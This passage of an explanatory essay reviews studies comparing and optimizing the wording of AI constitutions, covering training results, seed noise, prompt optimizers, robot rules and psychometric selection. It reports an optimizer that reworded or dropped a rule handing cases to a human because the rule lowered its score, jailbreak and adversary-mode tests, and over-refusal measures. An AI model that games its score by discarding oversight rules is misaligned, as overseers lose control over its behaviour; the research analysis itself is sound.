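The second half of C3AI compares two constitutions by training a model on each. Kyrychenko and colleagues started from OrpoLlama-3-8B, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, and trained it further on 11,230 conversations from Anthropic's harmlessness data. One model learned from preferences based on principles drawn at random from Anthropic's 58, and the other from preferences based on 15 of those principles, which the researchers had selected by a statistical analysis of the judge's verdicts. The training method, Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse responses, without a separate preference model.

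The researchers tested both models and the baseline on three safety benchmarks and two tests of general ability. The jailbreak benchmark contains disguised harmful requests, the misuse benchmark contains openly harmful ones, and the exaggerated safety benchmark checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

| Test | Baseline | 58 principles | 15 principles | Better score |
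| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreak | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 | Higher |
| Exaggerated safety | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 | Lower |
| Misuse | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 | Higher |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 | Higher |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 | Higher |

Both trained models beat the baseline on every test, so the training probably helped. The principles' contribution is less clear, because any sensible preference for harmless responses might have produced much of the gain. Training a third model on the same conversations, using a judge given no principle, would have helped measure that contribution.

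The comparison between the two constitutions is also only indirect evidence about wording. The shorter one leaves out 43 principles, so the models were trained on different content as well as different wording.

### Safer models that did worse by their own principles

Kyrychenko and colleagues also checked whether the trained models followed each principle. All three models answered 300 prompts from the test portion of the harmlessness data. For each of the 58 principles, Llama-3-8B then chose between a trained model's answer and the baseline's. A win rate of 50 percent would mean training had made no difference.

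The average win rate was 45.5 percent for the model trained on 58 principles and 45.9 percent for the one trained on 15. The models that did better on every benchmark therefore did slightly worse than the baseline by the principles themselves. The results varied widely between principles:

| The judge should choose the response that... | 58 principles | 15 principles | Among the 15? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
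| is least threatening or aggressive | 62.7% | 63.3% | Yes |
| avoids medical advice and any impression of medical expertise | 62.0% | 63.3% | No |
| makes the fewest unsupported assumptions about the user | 60.3% | 64.3% | No |
| answers in a friendly and socially acceptable manner | 25.7% | 23.3% | No |
| puts humanity's good above the assistant's own interests | 24.7% | 24.3% | Yes |
| shows ethical awareness without sounding condescending | 23.3% | 21.0% | Yes |

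This pattern is nearly the reverse of the one for human choices. When the researchers sorted the principles into six groups, the group about ethics, freedoms and rights matched people's choices best, and the group about neutrality, caution and cultural sensitivity matched them worst. The trained models did best on the group about caution and worst on the group about ethics. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models follow rules rigidly, which makes specific prohibitions easier to follow than abstract ideals.

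A simpler explanation is that the trained models refuse harmful requests more often than the baseline does, as the misuse scores suggest. The test prompts come from a collection of conversations meant to draw out harmful answers. A refusal isn't aggressive and contains no medical advice, so it does well on the cautious principles. It can also seem unfriendly or condescending, which would make it lose the comparison on the others. A model could therefore produce this whole pattern without having learned any individual principle.

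Comparing the two models roughly tests this explanation. If principles were drawn at random, each of the 58 would have guided about 190 of the 11,230 conversations, and each of the 15 about 750. If the models learned individual principles, the second model should therefore follow its 15 better than the first model does. The paper lists win rates for the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring principles, and ten of these twenty are among the 15. On those ten, the second model's win rate is 1.1 points higher on average. On the other ten, which were not in its constitution, the two models' averages are almost identical. Differences on single principles ranged from −3.7 to +5.7 points, so an average difference of 1.1 could easily be chance. The second model also did slightly better at avoiding medical advice, although its constitution had no principle about this.

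The judge is another source of doubt. For the first model, the two principles that list the same three qualities in different orders have win rates 24 points apart, more than half the range across all 58 principles. Kyrychenko and colleagues acknowledge that a different judge might have produced a different ranking. Clifford and colleagues found that different models applying principles agreed on 73 percent of their votes, less often than repeated runs of one model did.

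If Llama-3-8B labelled the training conversations as well as judging the test, the models could have learned its misreading of a principle and then scored higher for following it. That would raise the win rates, so it can't explain why the averages are below 50 percent.

### How heavily misuse would have to count

The benchmark scores don't give a single winner either. The 15 principles lead by 9.9 points on jailbreaks, while the 58 lead by 1.2 points on misuse. If a developer combines the two scores, the 58 principles win when:

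1.2 × weight of misuse > 9.9 × weight of jailbreaks

Misuse therefore has to count more than 8.25 times as much as jailbreaks. If the developer also weights exaggerated safety the same as jailbreaks, the 15 principles gain another 3 points and the required ratio rises to 10.75.

A ratio of eight to one could be realistic if the weights reflect how often each kind of request occurs. Suppose the scores for jailbreaks and misuse are the shares of harmful requests that a model handles safely, and users send 1,000 harmful requests. If 800 are open and 200 are disguised, the model trained on 58 principles fails on 324 and the model trained on 15 fails on 314. If 900 are open and 100 are disguised, the 58-principle model fails on 312 and the 15-principle model on about 313.

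The developer can count requests but has to judge how bad each failure is. Someone who disguises a request may be more determined to cause harm, which would be a reason to give jailbreaks extra weight. Kyrychenko and colleagues warn that the tests use different metrics whose values are not directly comparable, so giving the tests equal weight is also a judgment.

The threshold also depends heavily on the small gap in misuse scores. If the true gap is 3 points, a ratio of 3.3 is enough to reverse the ranking, but if the gap is zero, no weighting of these two tests can reverse it.

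### Training on the same wording twice

Two training runs on identical data can produce different models if they use different random seeds. A seed is a number that controls choices such as the order of the training examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) trained five models with different seeds for each combination of base model and data. They gave each model 440 unsafe instructions and counted how many it carried out. In the most extreme case, the share ranged from 73 to 82 percent across seeds.

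That spread of 9 points is nearly as large as the gap of 9.9 points on jailbreaks. The range of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.33 standard deviations, so a range of 9 points suggests a standard deviation of about 3.9. For two wordings with one training run each, the smallest difference that would be significant at the usual 5 percent level is then:

1.96 × √2 × 3.9 ≈ 10.8 points

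By this standard, even the jailbreak result could be due to the seed. But the standard comes from the most extreme of many settings, and Fraser and colleagues were training small models on ordinary instructions, without any principles, so the usual spread between seeds is probably smaller. The jailbreak gap is significant only if the standard deviation between seeds is below about 3.6 points, which is plausible, while the misuse gap is significant only if it is below about 0.4, which is much less plausible. Kyrychenko and colleagues report one model per constitution, so their results don't show how large the spread was.

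Larger studies also find an effect of the seed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the seed used in the last stage of training accounts for about a fifth of the variation in how often its 150 models failed to refuse.

More training runs are the remedy. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap *d*, when scores vary between seeds with standard deviation *s*, a developer needs about this many models per wording:

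n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

If *s* is 2 points, detecting a 2-point gap takes about 16 models per wording, and detecting the 1.2-point gap on misuse takes about 44. Differences between equivalent wordings are likely to be small, so this criterion requires the most models in the cases where developers would need it.

Some of the noise arises when the finished model answers, so reducing it doesn't require training more models. A model that samples at random may refuse a request once and comply the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that a single answer per prompt misclassifies 7.6 percent of prompts, and that ten or more answers give 98 percent reliability. Extra answers make the score of one trained model more precise, but they don't measure how a model trained with another seed would have scored.

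### Other training data can outweigh the text

Even with many seeds, the effect of a wording may depend on the rest of the training data. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a written charter. This is closer to teaching a long constitution than to labelling pairs with short principles. The models had to choose a ship for a trading run, either by following the charter's seven clauses or by maximising profit.

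The researchers trained a model on 190 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such documents, then gave it 8,192 practice examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. In tests where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. In another run, they replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favoured profit, and the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time.

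In conversation, however, the two models knew the clauses about equally well and claimed to prefer rules to profit at similar rates. A developer who compared them only by asking about their principles would have missed the 77-point difference in their decisions. Tests of a wording should therefore include tasks in which following the principle means giving something up.

The tests also need to cover cases that the training examples don't demonstrate. When the examples covered only five of the seven clauses, models learned those five perfectly with or without the charter documents. On the other two clauses, the documents raised compliance from 19 to 53 percent in one model and from 26 to 37 percent in another. Any difference in effect between two versions of a constitution is therefore more likely to show up in cases the examples don't cover.

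The training method also matters. In another model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised training on the practice task, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may not match those of leading AI companies. A developer should compare wordings using the final model's training process.

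### Prompting instead of training

A developer can avoid these costs by putting each text in the model's prompt instead of training on it. In *MedConstBench*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this with ten open models and 800 questions about medical ethics, half of them clinical dilemmas written for the study. Each model answered with no constitution, with the American Medical Association's principles, with World Health Organization (WHO) guidance on AI in health, and with a short safety prompt based on "first, do no harm". The other nine models scored each answer from 0 to 2 on twelve criteria, three each for autonomy, avoiding harm, beneficence (doing good) and justice.

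On the dilemmas, the WHO text gave the best overall score for eight of the ten models, but Llama-3-8B fell from 1.57 without a constitution to 1.25 with it. For the nine models other than Llama, the average changes under the WHO text were:

| Principle | No constitution | WHO text | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Justice | 1.37 | 1.58 | +0.21 |
| Autonomy | 1.65 | 1.79 | +0.13 |
| Avoiding harm | 1.78 | 1.82 | +0.04 |
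| Beneficence | 1.90 | 1.92 | +0.03 |

Beneficence scores could hardly improve because they were already close to the maximum of 2. Even if a benchmark measures something important, a developer can't use it to choose between wordings when every candidate scores near the top.

Llama's scores fell on all four principles, which looks more like a general failure to give useful answers than a shift in values. The same text slightly improved its score on the other 400 questions, which were more abstract. C3AI also uses Llama-3-8B as its judge and trains models from the same family, so Llama's unusual response to one text is another reason to repeat those experiments with other models.

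Because no text was best for every model, Yang and colleagues propose choosing a text separately for each model. Their rule excludes any text that lowers the score on any of the four principles by more than 0.1, then picks the remaining text that does best on the developer's top priority. On the dilemmas, this raised the lowest overall score of any model from 1.25, when every model used the WHO text, to 1.67. About 30 questions were usually enough to make the same choice as all 400. The rule prevents a large gain on one principle from hiding a loss on another, but someone still has to set the limit and the priority.

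The four texts differ in content, so these results don't show how equivalent wordings compare. A text that works in a prompt also may not work in training. A prompted model has the text available whenever it answers, while a principle in the 2022 method affects the finished assistant only through the revisions and labels produced during training. Prompting is therefore a good way to drop candidates that clearly fail, but a less reliable way to choose between close ones.

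### The idea of safety inside a benchmark

Evaluation scores depend on someone's judgment of what counts as a good answer, so they aren't necessarily more objective than a drafter's opinion. Many safety tests are refusal benchmarks, which Fraser and colleagues describe as sets of harmful questions to which refusing is the only safe response. The one they used, SORRY-Bench, includes requests for medical, financial and legal advice. One of Anthropic's principles discourages specific legal advice but allows general answers about the law. A developer who deleted the permission to give general answers would probably get a model that refuses more legal questions and scores better. The principle was meant to settle whether an assistant should answer such questions, but the people who created the benchmark have already decided much of that.

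The same *built-in value choice* can favour one text over another in *MedConstBench*. The WHO guidance stresses patient autonomy and fair access to care. The scoring criteria for justice reward attention to vulnerable groups and accessibility, so a model that repeats the guidance will gain points on justice. Yang and colleagues found that their panel's scores correlated with human scores at 0.76, almost as high as the correlation between human scorers. This shows that the panel scores much as people do, but not that the twelve criteria give each ethical concern the right weight.

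A *shared source* is easier to avoid, because a developer can use a benchmark made by people who didn't help write the constitution or label the data. C3AI's safety benchmarks are more independent in this way than its win rates. *Success by definition* can still occur if a developer defines good behaviour as a high score. If a benchmark only rewarded refusals, the best assistant by that definition would be one that refuses everything, so developers also need tests such as exaggerated safety.

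A benchmark can also miss the difference between two wordings completely. Suppose a refusal benchmark includes the student's question about the rack and counts any explanation as a failure. One model describes the rack and condemns torture, while the other only describes it. Both fail, so their scores don't show the one respect in which the wordings differ. To compare the wordings, the developer would have to ask both models questions like this one and decide beforehand whether a condemnation makes the answer better or worse.

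## Letting an optimizer search for the wording

Developers can rank existing wordings by reading them, measuring their agreement with human choices or comparing their evaluation scores. A program can also alternate between writing and ranking, using the scores from one round to guide the next round of rewording. Engineers call such a program a prompt optimizer because they mostly use it to improve the instructions in a prompt. OpenAI's automated editing of the Model Spec was a small-scale search of this kind. He et al. similarly trained their rewriter to reduce disagreement among judges.

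### How the search works

The developer needs a starting wording, a judge and a collection of human choices between responses. The search then runs as follows:

1. Split the human choices into a training set, a validation set and a test set, and put the starting wording on a shortlist.
2. Have the judge apply every wording on the shortlist to a batch of training pairs, and collect the pairs on which it disagrees with people.
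3. Show these disagreements to a language model and ask it for several new versions of each wording.
4. Discard any version that no longer means the same as the starting wording.
5. Score the remaining versions by their agreement with people on the validation set.
6. Keep the best few wordings, old or new, as the next shortlist, and return to step 2 until the scores stop rising.
7. Score the winner and the starting wording once on the test set.

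The model that writes the new versions never sees the validation pairs, but those pairs are still used to choose among the versions, so the chosen version's final score must come from fresh pairs.

If the shortlist holds 4 wordings and the model writes 3 new versions of each per round, a 30-round search will produce 360 new versions. Scoring each one on 300 validation pairs will take 108,000 verdicts, 18 times as many as for 20 fixed wordings. At the price Clifford and colleagues paid for their model calls, this would still cost less than $100.

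An optimizer for ordinary tasks can skip step 4 because any prompt that raises the score will do, but a developer who wants equivalent wordings needs that step. If each rewording has a 3 percent chance of changing the meaning, about the failure rate that Weng and colleagues found, the meaning survives ten rewordings in a row only 74 percent of the time (0.97¹⁰). The real figure could be lower, because the search favours any change of meaning that raises the score. The check should therefore compare each version with the starting wording, not with the version just before it.

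General-purpose optimizers mostly have easier targets than a principle of conduct. In *SPLICE*, Acharya, Studans and colleagues (2026) compared their own optimizer with published results for GEPA, another general optimizer. GEPA's tasks were competition mathematics, science questions, reasoning puzzles, classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and delegating requests without revealing private information. The privacy task is the closest to a principle, and GEPA raised the score on it from 78.6 to 94.5. But on the film reviews, GEPA's prompt scored 42.0 percent, lower than the original prompt's 44.6 percent. GEPA did not have to word a training principle in any of these tests. It technically could, since it needs only a text and a score, but the developer would have to supply the score.

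### Amending robot constitutions

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a related loop to write rules for robots. They put the rules in the prompt of a model that judges whether an instruction to the robot would break them, rather than training a model on the rules.

The researchers started from ordinary pictures of homes and offices. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested a dangerous change to each scene, such as adding a small child next to the robot or a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator made the change. Gemini then invented situations for the new picture, along with good and bad instructions and rules against the bad ones. One rule forbids the robot to point a running chainsaw at any living being. A merging step then built a constitution from the long list of rules, adding a rule only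 if the constitution didn't already cover it and the addition caused no ethical conflict.

The researchers then had a model amend each rule:

1. Invent a case in which the rule gives the wrong result.
2. Amend the rule so that it handles the case.
3. Repeat until the model finds no further case.

For example, Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics forbids robots from injuring humans, which could stop them from performing life-saving surgery. The amendment tells robots to minimize harm instead.

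Unlike the search described above, this loop uses no score. The researchers afterwards compared 339 constitutions on a benchmark with 1,140 human labels, which record whether people considered an instruction undesirable. A constitution's score is the share of cases in which the model's verdict matches the label. The model judged each case in a normal mode and in an adversary mode, where its prompt told it to treat good as bad and bad as good but still follow the constitution strictly. The headline figure is the average of the scores in the two modes.

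| Constitution | Rounds of amendment | Characters | Normal | Adversary | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| 32 generated rules | 0 | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 5 | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules | 10 | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |
| Asimov's three laws | 0 | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
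| Asimov's three laws | 10 | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| Two rules labelled "Most Humans" | 5 | 1,162 | 88.7% | 67.8% | 78.3% |

Five rounds of amendment raised the average for the 32 rules from 68.7 to 80.6 percent, with about two thirds of that gain coming from the adversary mode. The text also became eleven times as long, so the improvement probably came more from added content than from better phrasing. Sermanet and colleagues suggest that a long, specific constitution leaves less room for the model's own idea of what is good, which the adversary mode corrupts.

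In normal mode, the longest constitution scores a point less than the two "Most Humans" rules, which are about 250 times shorter. It scores higher than they do once adversary mode counts for more than about 7 percent of the average. Developers therefore have little reason to use the long text unless they expect someone to tamper with the model.

The amendments made Asimov's laws worse. The first round alone lowered their average from 75.1 to 69.7 percent, and a search that accepts only immediate improvements would have rejected it. But such a search might also have missed the best result, because the first round lowered the score of the 128 rules too, from 74.5 to 72.5 percent, before later rounds raised it to 84.3 percent.

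The top score is less impressive than it looks, partly because the researchers used the same labels to find the best of 339 constitutions and to report its score, so some of its lead is luck. The test and the rules also share a source, because Gemini wrote the situations, instructions and rules in a single step. The researchers derived the rules only from the training portion of the data, but any danger Gemini left out will be missing from the test portion too, and a constitution that ignores it will lose no points. The benchmark also includes a set of ethical dilemmas that the researchers made from cases invented in the amendment loop.

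The human labels can help catch wrong answers but not missing questions. Of the 1,140 labels, 789 are for machine-made scenes. Sermanet and colleagues also assembled 59 scenes by hand, partly because generated data may have unforeseen biases, but none of the labels cover those scenes.

### Replacing an expensive score with a prediction

A search that produces 360 versions can't train a model on each one. It could instead use a surrogate, which predicts the result of training with much less compute. Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a search of this kind in *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*. Their "constitution" is a list of good and bad strategies for editing a prompt to change how a model responds, rather than a set of principles for the model. Each edit adds, removes or replaces a single concept, such as changing "a man" to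 "a woman".

The researchers set three tasks for the edits: making a model answer in fewer than 50 words, making it fail at a mathematics problem, and making an image generator produce a picture that doesn't match its caption. In the first and most resource-intensive step, they applied many edits, ran the target model on the results, and had an automated rater mark each one as a success or a failure.

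The search used only the stored results. A language model read a draft constitution and predicted which mark the rater had given each edit. The draft's score was the share of correct predictions. An optimizer took the predictions for batches of training examples and rewrote the constitution to correct the mistakes. Scores on the validation set determined which draft was kept, and that draft was then scored on a test set.

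| Target model and task | Correct predictions, first and final draft | Success without a constitution | Success with the final one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, word limit | 94.7%, 94.7% | 25.5% | 74.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mathematics | 68.2%, 78.5% | 17.5% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5, mathematics | 68.8%, 76.2% | 13.4% | 61.8% |
| o4-mini, mathematics | 55.4%, 69.5% | 10.1% | 87.4% |
| Imagen 4, mismatched images | 82.1%, 92.1% | 83.6% | 97.0% |

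Across all 14 combinations of model and task, the success rate rose by 186 percent on average, almost tripling. Kalibhat and colleagues call this a boost of 1.86 times. The increases range from 9 to 768 percent, so the average depends heavily on a few large ones.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search, because the baseline had no constitution. For three of the seven models with the word limit, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, the final draft predicted no better than the first. Success still rose sharply, so the first draft might have done just as well. Testing the search would require comparing success under the first and final drafts.

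Better predictions don't necessarily mean better results either. Among the four models with the mathematics task, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the most accurate final constitution and the lowest success rate. This comparison is across different target models, so it doesn't prove that the surrogate ranks constitutions badly, but it is a reason to check whether it does.

A surrogate for training principles would first need real results to learn from, such as those from models trained on a few dozen different wordings. The search would then tend to find phrasings that the surrogate overrates, because it selects for high scores. A developer should therefore train models on the last few candidates and compare how they behave. Even that comparison depends on how reliably the behaviour is scored. Kalibhat and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed their automated rater was reliable, which may not hold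 for every model and task.

### A formula for the social good

In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) used a search to write rules for a small society of six AI agents. The agents are split into two teams, and each team gathers wood, stone and gems on a six-by-six grid to try to complete a building project. Every ten turns, the game eliminates the agent that has contributed least, so only two can survive all 40 turns. Agents can share resources and send messages, but they can also steal and attack.

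The researchers summarized the welfare of this society in a score:

score = 0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

Productivity is progress on the two projects, survival is the share of agents left at the end, and conflict is the frequency of attacks and thefts. A negative result counts as zero. Since at most a third of the agents survive, the highest possible score is 0.6.

The search ran for 30 rounds with three populations of constitutions, which exchanged their best members every five rounds. A language model rewrote the rules based on their scores. The comparison constitutions included one that required agents to be helpful, harmless and honest, and another written by Claude 4.5 Opus.

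| Constitution | Productivity | Survival | Conflict | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpful, harmless and honest | 30% | 33% | 0% | 0.249 |
| Written by Claude | 51% | 33% | 9% | 0.332 |
| Evolved | 91% | 33% | 0% | 0.556 |

The evolved constitution more than doubles the first score, entirely through higher productivity. Survival is the same, and neither society has any conflict. The most important evolved rule is "Deposit First", which requires an agent carrying a needed resource to deliver it immediately. Messages and other social acts made up 62 percent of agents' actions under the other constitution and 0.9 percent under the evolved one.

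Deposit First is clearly better than "be helpful" for building a shelter quickly, but it is less clear that the resulting society is better. The evolved constitution has no rule about honesty, because the formula gives no credit for it. Its stated reason for the rule against violence is that avoiding conflict "protects score". Kumar and colleagues varied the three weights and found that the evolved constitution always came first, but no choice of weights can reward a quality that the formula leaves out.

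The search also got help from its rewriting prompt, which asked whether the rules were specific enough and whether agents were wasting turns. Those questions point toward the researchers' main findings, that specific rules and fewer messages work better. Claude had less information and only one attempt. The researchers describe it as knowing the objective, but the prompt they print explains the game without giving the formula. The experiment therefore shows that repeated feedback on a score raises that score, which is useful to know but provides little evidence about who writes better rules for a society.

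A follow-up study shows how easily a scoring formula can miss its purpose. In *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game*, Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2026) set a red team against a blue team and wanted the search to produce hostile rules for red. They first scored red on its own productivity and survival, with no reward for harming blue. Over 30 rounds, red's rules became better at building red's projects, and red's score had almost no correlation with blue's (0.09). When the researchers scored red by its lead over blue, the search began to produce real competition.

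### When the score is noisy

The follow-up also tested a score that was right on average but unreliable. Blue kept the evolved constitution from the earlier study, and red's score was 1 minus blue's. The researchers estimated each candidate's score from two simulated games. Red reached 0.871 in round 5 but fell to 0.508 by round 30. Rules about productive work reappeared in its constitution, although the starting rules excluded such work and the score gave no credit for it.

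With five games per candidate, the decline disappeared, and red finished at 0.825. Adding rounds instead of games did not prevent the decline. A 60-round run with two games per candidate reached 0.917 in round 23 but ended at 0.516. Kumar and colleagues attribute the decline to a combination of noisy scores and a rewriting model that tends to add productive rules, which the noisy scores fail to filter out. Each of these settings ran only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

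The same could happen to a principle about torture. If the rewriting model tends to soften strong verbs, "discourages and opposes" will gradually become milder unless the score reliably penalizes the change, which a score based on a few dozen validation pairs won't do.

Acharya and colleagues score each candidate once and keep that score for as long as the candidate stays on the shortlist, so the best validation score can never fall. But a rising validation score can overstate the real improvement. In one experiment on film reviews, their search gained 5.9 points on the validation set but only 0.1 points on the test set.

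### Tuning a rubric to human ratings

Rubrics suit an optimizer better than principles do, because developers can compare the ratings a rubric produces with human ratings. Acharya and colleagues optimized rubrics using HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rate responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their score was the rank correlation between the judge's ratings and the human ratings, averaged over the five qualities. It equals 1 when both put the responses in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

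A hand-written rubric averaged 0.555 across six judges, and the best search raised this to 0.674. Feedback seems to have been essential, because when a model wrote up to 15 new versions in one go and the program kept the best, the result was worse on average than the original rubric. Acharya and colleagues report no test score for the rubric, and the 0.674 comes from the same 400 examples that the search used for selection, so the true improvement is probably smaller.

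A person can read and assess the changes the search made. In one, the judge must treat complexity and verbosity as descriptions rather than faults, so they don't lower a response's overall rating. Another requires the judge to name a specific claim that is clearly wrong and central to the answer before giving a 3, and otherwise to give a 4. Both seem reasonable, but both amount to a view of what a good answer is. The score used in the search did not include the overall rating, which the first change affects, so the search never compared that rating with human opinion. More generally, edits to a rubric can keep its agreement with a benchmark while changing its verdicts on cases outside the benchmark.

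#### A rule that costs points

Acharya and colleagues also tested what an optimizer does to a rule that lowers the score. A model had to classify snippets of film reviews by sentiment, and its prompt contained seven fixed requirements. One required the model to pass any snippet that mentioned "film" or "movie" to a human instead of classifying it. The score counted only correct classifications, so the snippets that the model passed on could not add to it. The rule applied to 26 percent of the snippets, and before any optimization the model followed it 96.5 percent of the time.

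The researchers ran the same optimizer under four conditions, three times each. After the search, they measured accuracy again with credit for obeying the rule.

| What the optimizer could edit | Versions that changed or dropped the rule | Score the optimizer saw | Score with credit for the rule | Obedience to the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything except the seven requirements | 0% | 49.3 | 58.5 | 66.8% |
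| Everything, section by section | 98.2% | 59.8 | 41.4 | 0.0% |
| Everything, as one block of text | 88.2% | 59.4 | 41.6 | 0.1% |
| Everything, with a request to leave the requirements alone | 72.8% | 58.9 | 40.2 | 1.4% |

The optimizers that could edit the rule raised the score they were given by about 10 points but lowered the score that mattered by about 17. They left the other six requirements alone, since following those didn't lower their score. Asking the optimizer not to edit the rule kept it from deleting the rule, but it still reworded the rule in 297 of 408 versions, and the model almost never followed it afterwards. Most versions in the one-block condition also kept a rule with the same name that no longer had any effect.

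Anyone who searches among supposedly equivalent wordings runs this risk. Each new version of the rule may have looked like a paraphrase, and a drafter who skimmed the final prompt would have found a rule about passing snippets to a human. The drafter would have noticed the change only by testing the prompt on snippets that trigger the rule.

Locking the rule's text didn't fully protect it either. Obedience to the rule still fell from 96.5 to 66.8 percent, probably because the optimizer had rewritten the instructions around it. A developer who optimizes one principle in a constitution should therefore retest the others, even if their wording hasn't changed.

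Acharya and colleagues created the conflict on purpose, with one model and one task, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings. But a milder version of the conflict is likely whenever a principle requires something that raters don't reward. If people usually prefer the description of the rack without a condemnation, a search for agreement with people may favor wordings weaker than "opposes".

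### Pressing harder on the same criterion

An optimizer uses only the criterion it is given, but it searches more extensively for wordings that satisfy it, which makes the criterion's faults more serious. Suppose a drafter has written two sensible wordings about thoroughness and picks the one that agrees better with raters who like long answers. At worst, the drafter ends up with the less good of two acceptable principles. A search that writes 360 versions can move past the acceptable ones to a rule that simply rewards length. Scoring by the same criterion would not rule this out, just as it did not rule out the rule favouring "overly lengthy" answers.

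Developers are open to the charge of *success by definition* when they report the optimized score as the achievement. Kumar and colleagues write that their search improved societal stability by 123 percent. The score from their formula rose by that much, but this doesn't show that the society became more stable in any ordinary sense. Sermanet and colleagues are more careful about their own measure, and advise caution in selecting constitutions "purely based on maximum alignment".

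A *shared source* is common because using one model throughout is convenient. Gemini wrote the robots' rules and the test questions, and also applied the constitutions. In the society of six agents, a single model rewrote the rules and played every agent, so the winning rules may work better for that model than for others. Human labels or ratings reduce the problem, as in the work on rubrics, and so does a scorer that the optimizer never learns from. In *Aligning Autoresearch* by Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), AI agents build difficult tests for other models, and the researchers run additional models on the tests without showing the agents the results. If a test is hard only for the models whose results the agent saw, the agent has probably exploited those models' weaknesses. A developer could likewise leave a second judge, from another company, out of the search and check whether the winning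 wording also does better with that judge.

The scoring formula contains the *built-in value choice*. Leaving out honesty, counting the adversary mode as half the score, and giving no credit for passing a snippet to a human are all decisions about what matters. A drafter comparing two wordings can notice a consideration that nobody listed, but the optimizer uses only the score, so anything the formula omits is ignored in every round.

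Defenders of optimizers can argue that this is an advantage, because the objective is explicit, whereas drafters rarely record why they preferred one verb to another. Anyone who reads the formula for the society of six can see that it omits honesty, add a term for it, and run the search again. The result is also ordinary text, so a developer can reject it as easily as a colleague's draft. Sermanet and colleagues give humans the final say over their generated constitutions and expect people to add and remove rules before using them.

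The defence is strongest for short texts. A person can compare two versions of a one-sentence principle in a minute, and rejecting one wastes only computing time. The robot constitution with the highest score runs to almost 300,000 characters, about the length of a short novel, and Sermanet and colleagues concede that this is very long for people to read and analyse. In the film-review test, the locked rule lost much of its force although its wording had not changed, so reading it did not reveal the problem. To reject a bad result, the developer needs to see the text alongside the verdicts it produces, including verdicts on cases that the score left out.

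## Psychometric selection from patterns among principles

An optimizer needs a score for each wording. Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that studies measurement, offers a way to choose among principles based on how they relate to each other.

Questionnaire designers usually write more items than they need, ask people to answer all of them, and study which answers correlate. Items whose answers correlate probably reflect the same trait. The designers then drop items that fit no group and items that duplicate another. Duplicates make a questionnaire look better than it is, because they raise its reliability without covering more of the trait. *Development and Validation of a New Measure of Work Annoyance* warns that a designer who only wants items to correlate highly may end up with "basically the same item written over and over".

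In C3AI, Kyrychenko and colleagues applied this procedure to principles, treating each principle as a questionnaire item and each conversation as a person answering it. They wanted a shorter constitution, but dropping one of two paraphrases also means choosing a wording.

### From verdicts to clusters

The procedure has seven steps:

1. **Matrix.** Each row is a conversation and each column a principle. An entry is 1 if the judge, following that principle, picks the response that people preferred, and 0 otherwise.
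2. **Correlations.** Software calculates how closely each pair of columns agrees. With 185 principles there are 17,020 pairs.
3. **Network.** Each principle becomes a point, and links join related principles.
4. **Clusters.** An algorithm looks for groups of principles with stronger links to each other than to the rest. Steps 2 to 4 are called Exploratory Graph Analysis (EGA).
5. **Bootstrap.** The software repeats the analysis on 500 artificial samples that imitate drawing the conversations again. A principle's stability is the share of runs in which it lands in its usual cluster.
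6. **Redundancy.** Unique Variable Analysis (UVA) looks for principles with nearly the same links.
7. **Selection.** A principle survives if it isn't redundant, its stability is above 0.9, and its loading, the strength of its links within the network, is above 0.25.

In the third step, the software package EGAnet by default uses partial correlations as the links between items and sets weak links to zero (Golino and Christensen, 2025, *Exploratory Graph Analysis*, the package's manual). A partial correlation is the relationship that remains between two items after accounting for all the others.

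Kyrychenko and colleagues used 1,800 conversations, found six clusters, and cut the 185 principles to 14. They then ran the procedure on Anthropic's 58 principles alone, using 300 conversations about harmlessness, and kept 15.

### Which of two paraphrases survives

Suppose a developer has four principles, which tell the judge to choose the response that:

- A: is less harmful
- B: has a harmfulness of lesser degree
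- C: is friendlier
- D: avoids medical advice

A and B mean the same thing, though B is clumsy. The table shows the judge's verdicts on ten conversations, with 1 for the first response and 0 for the second.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
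| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
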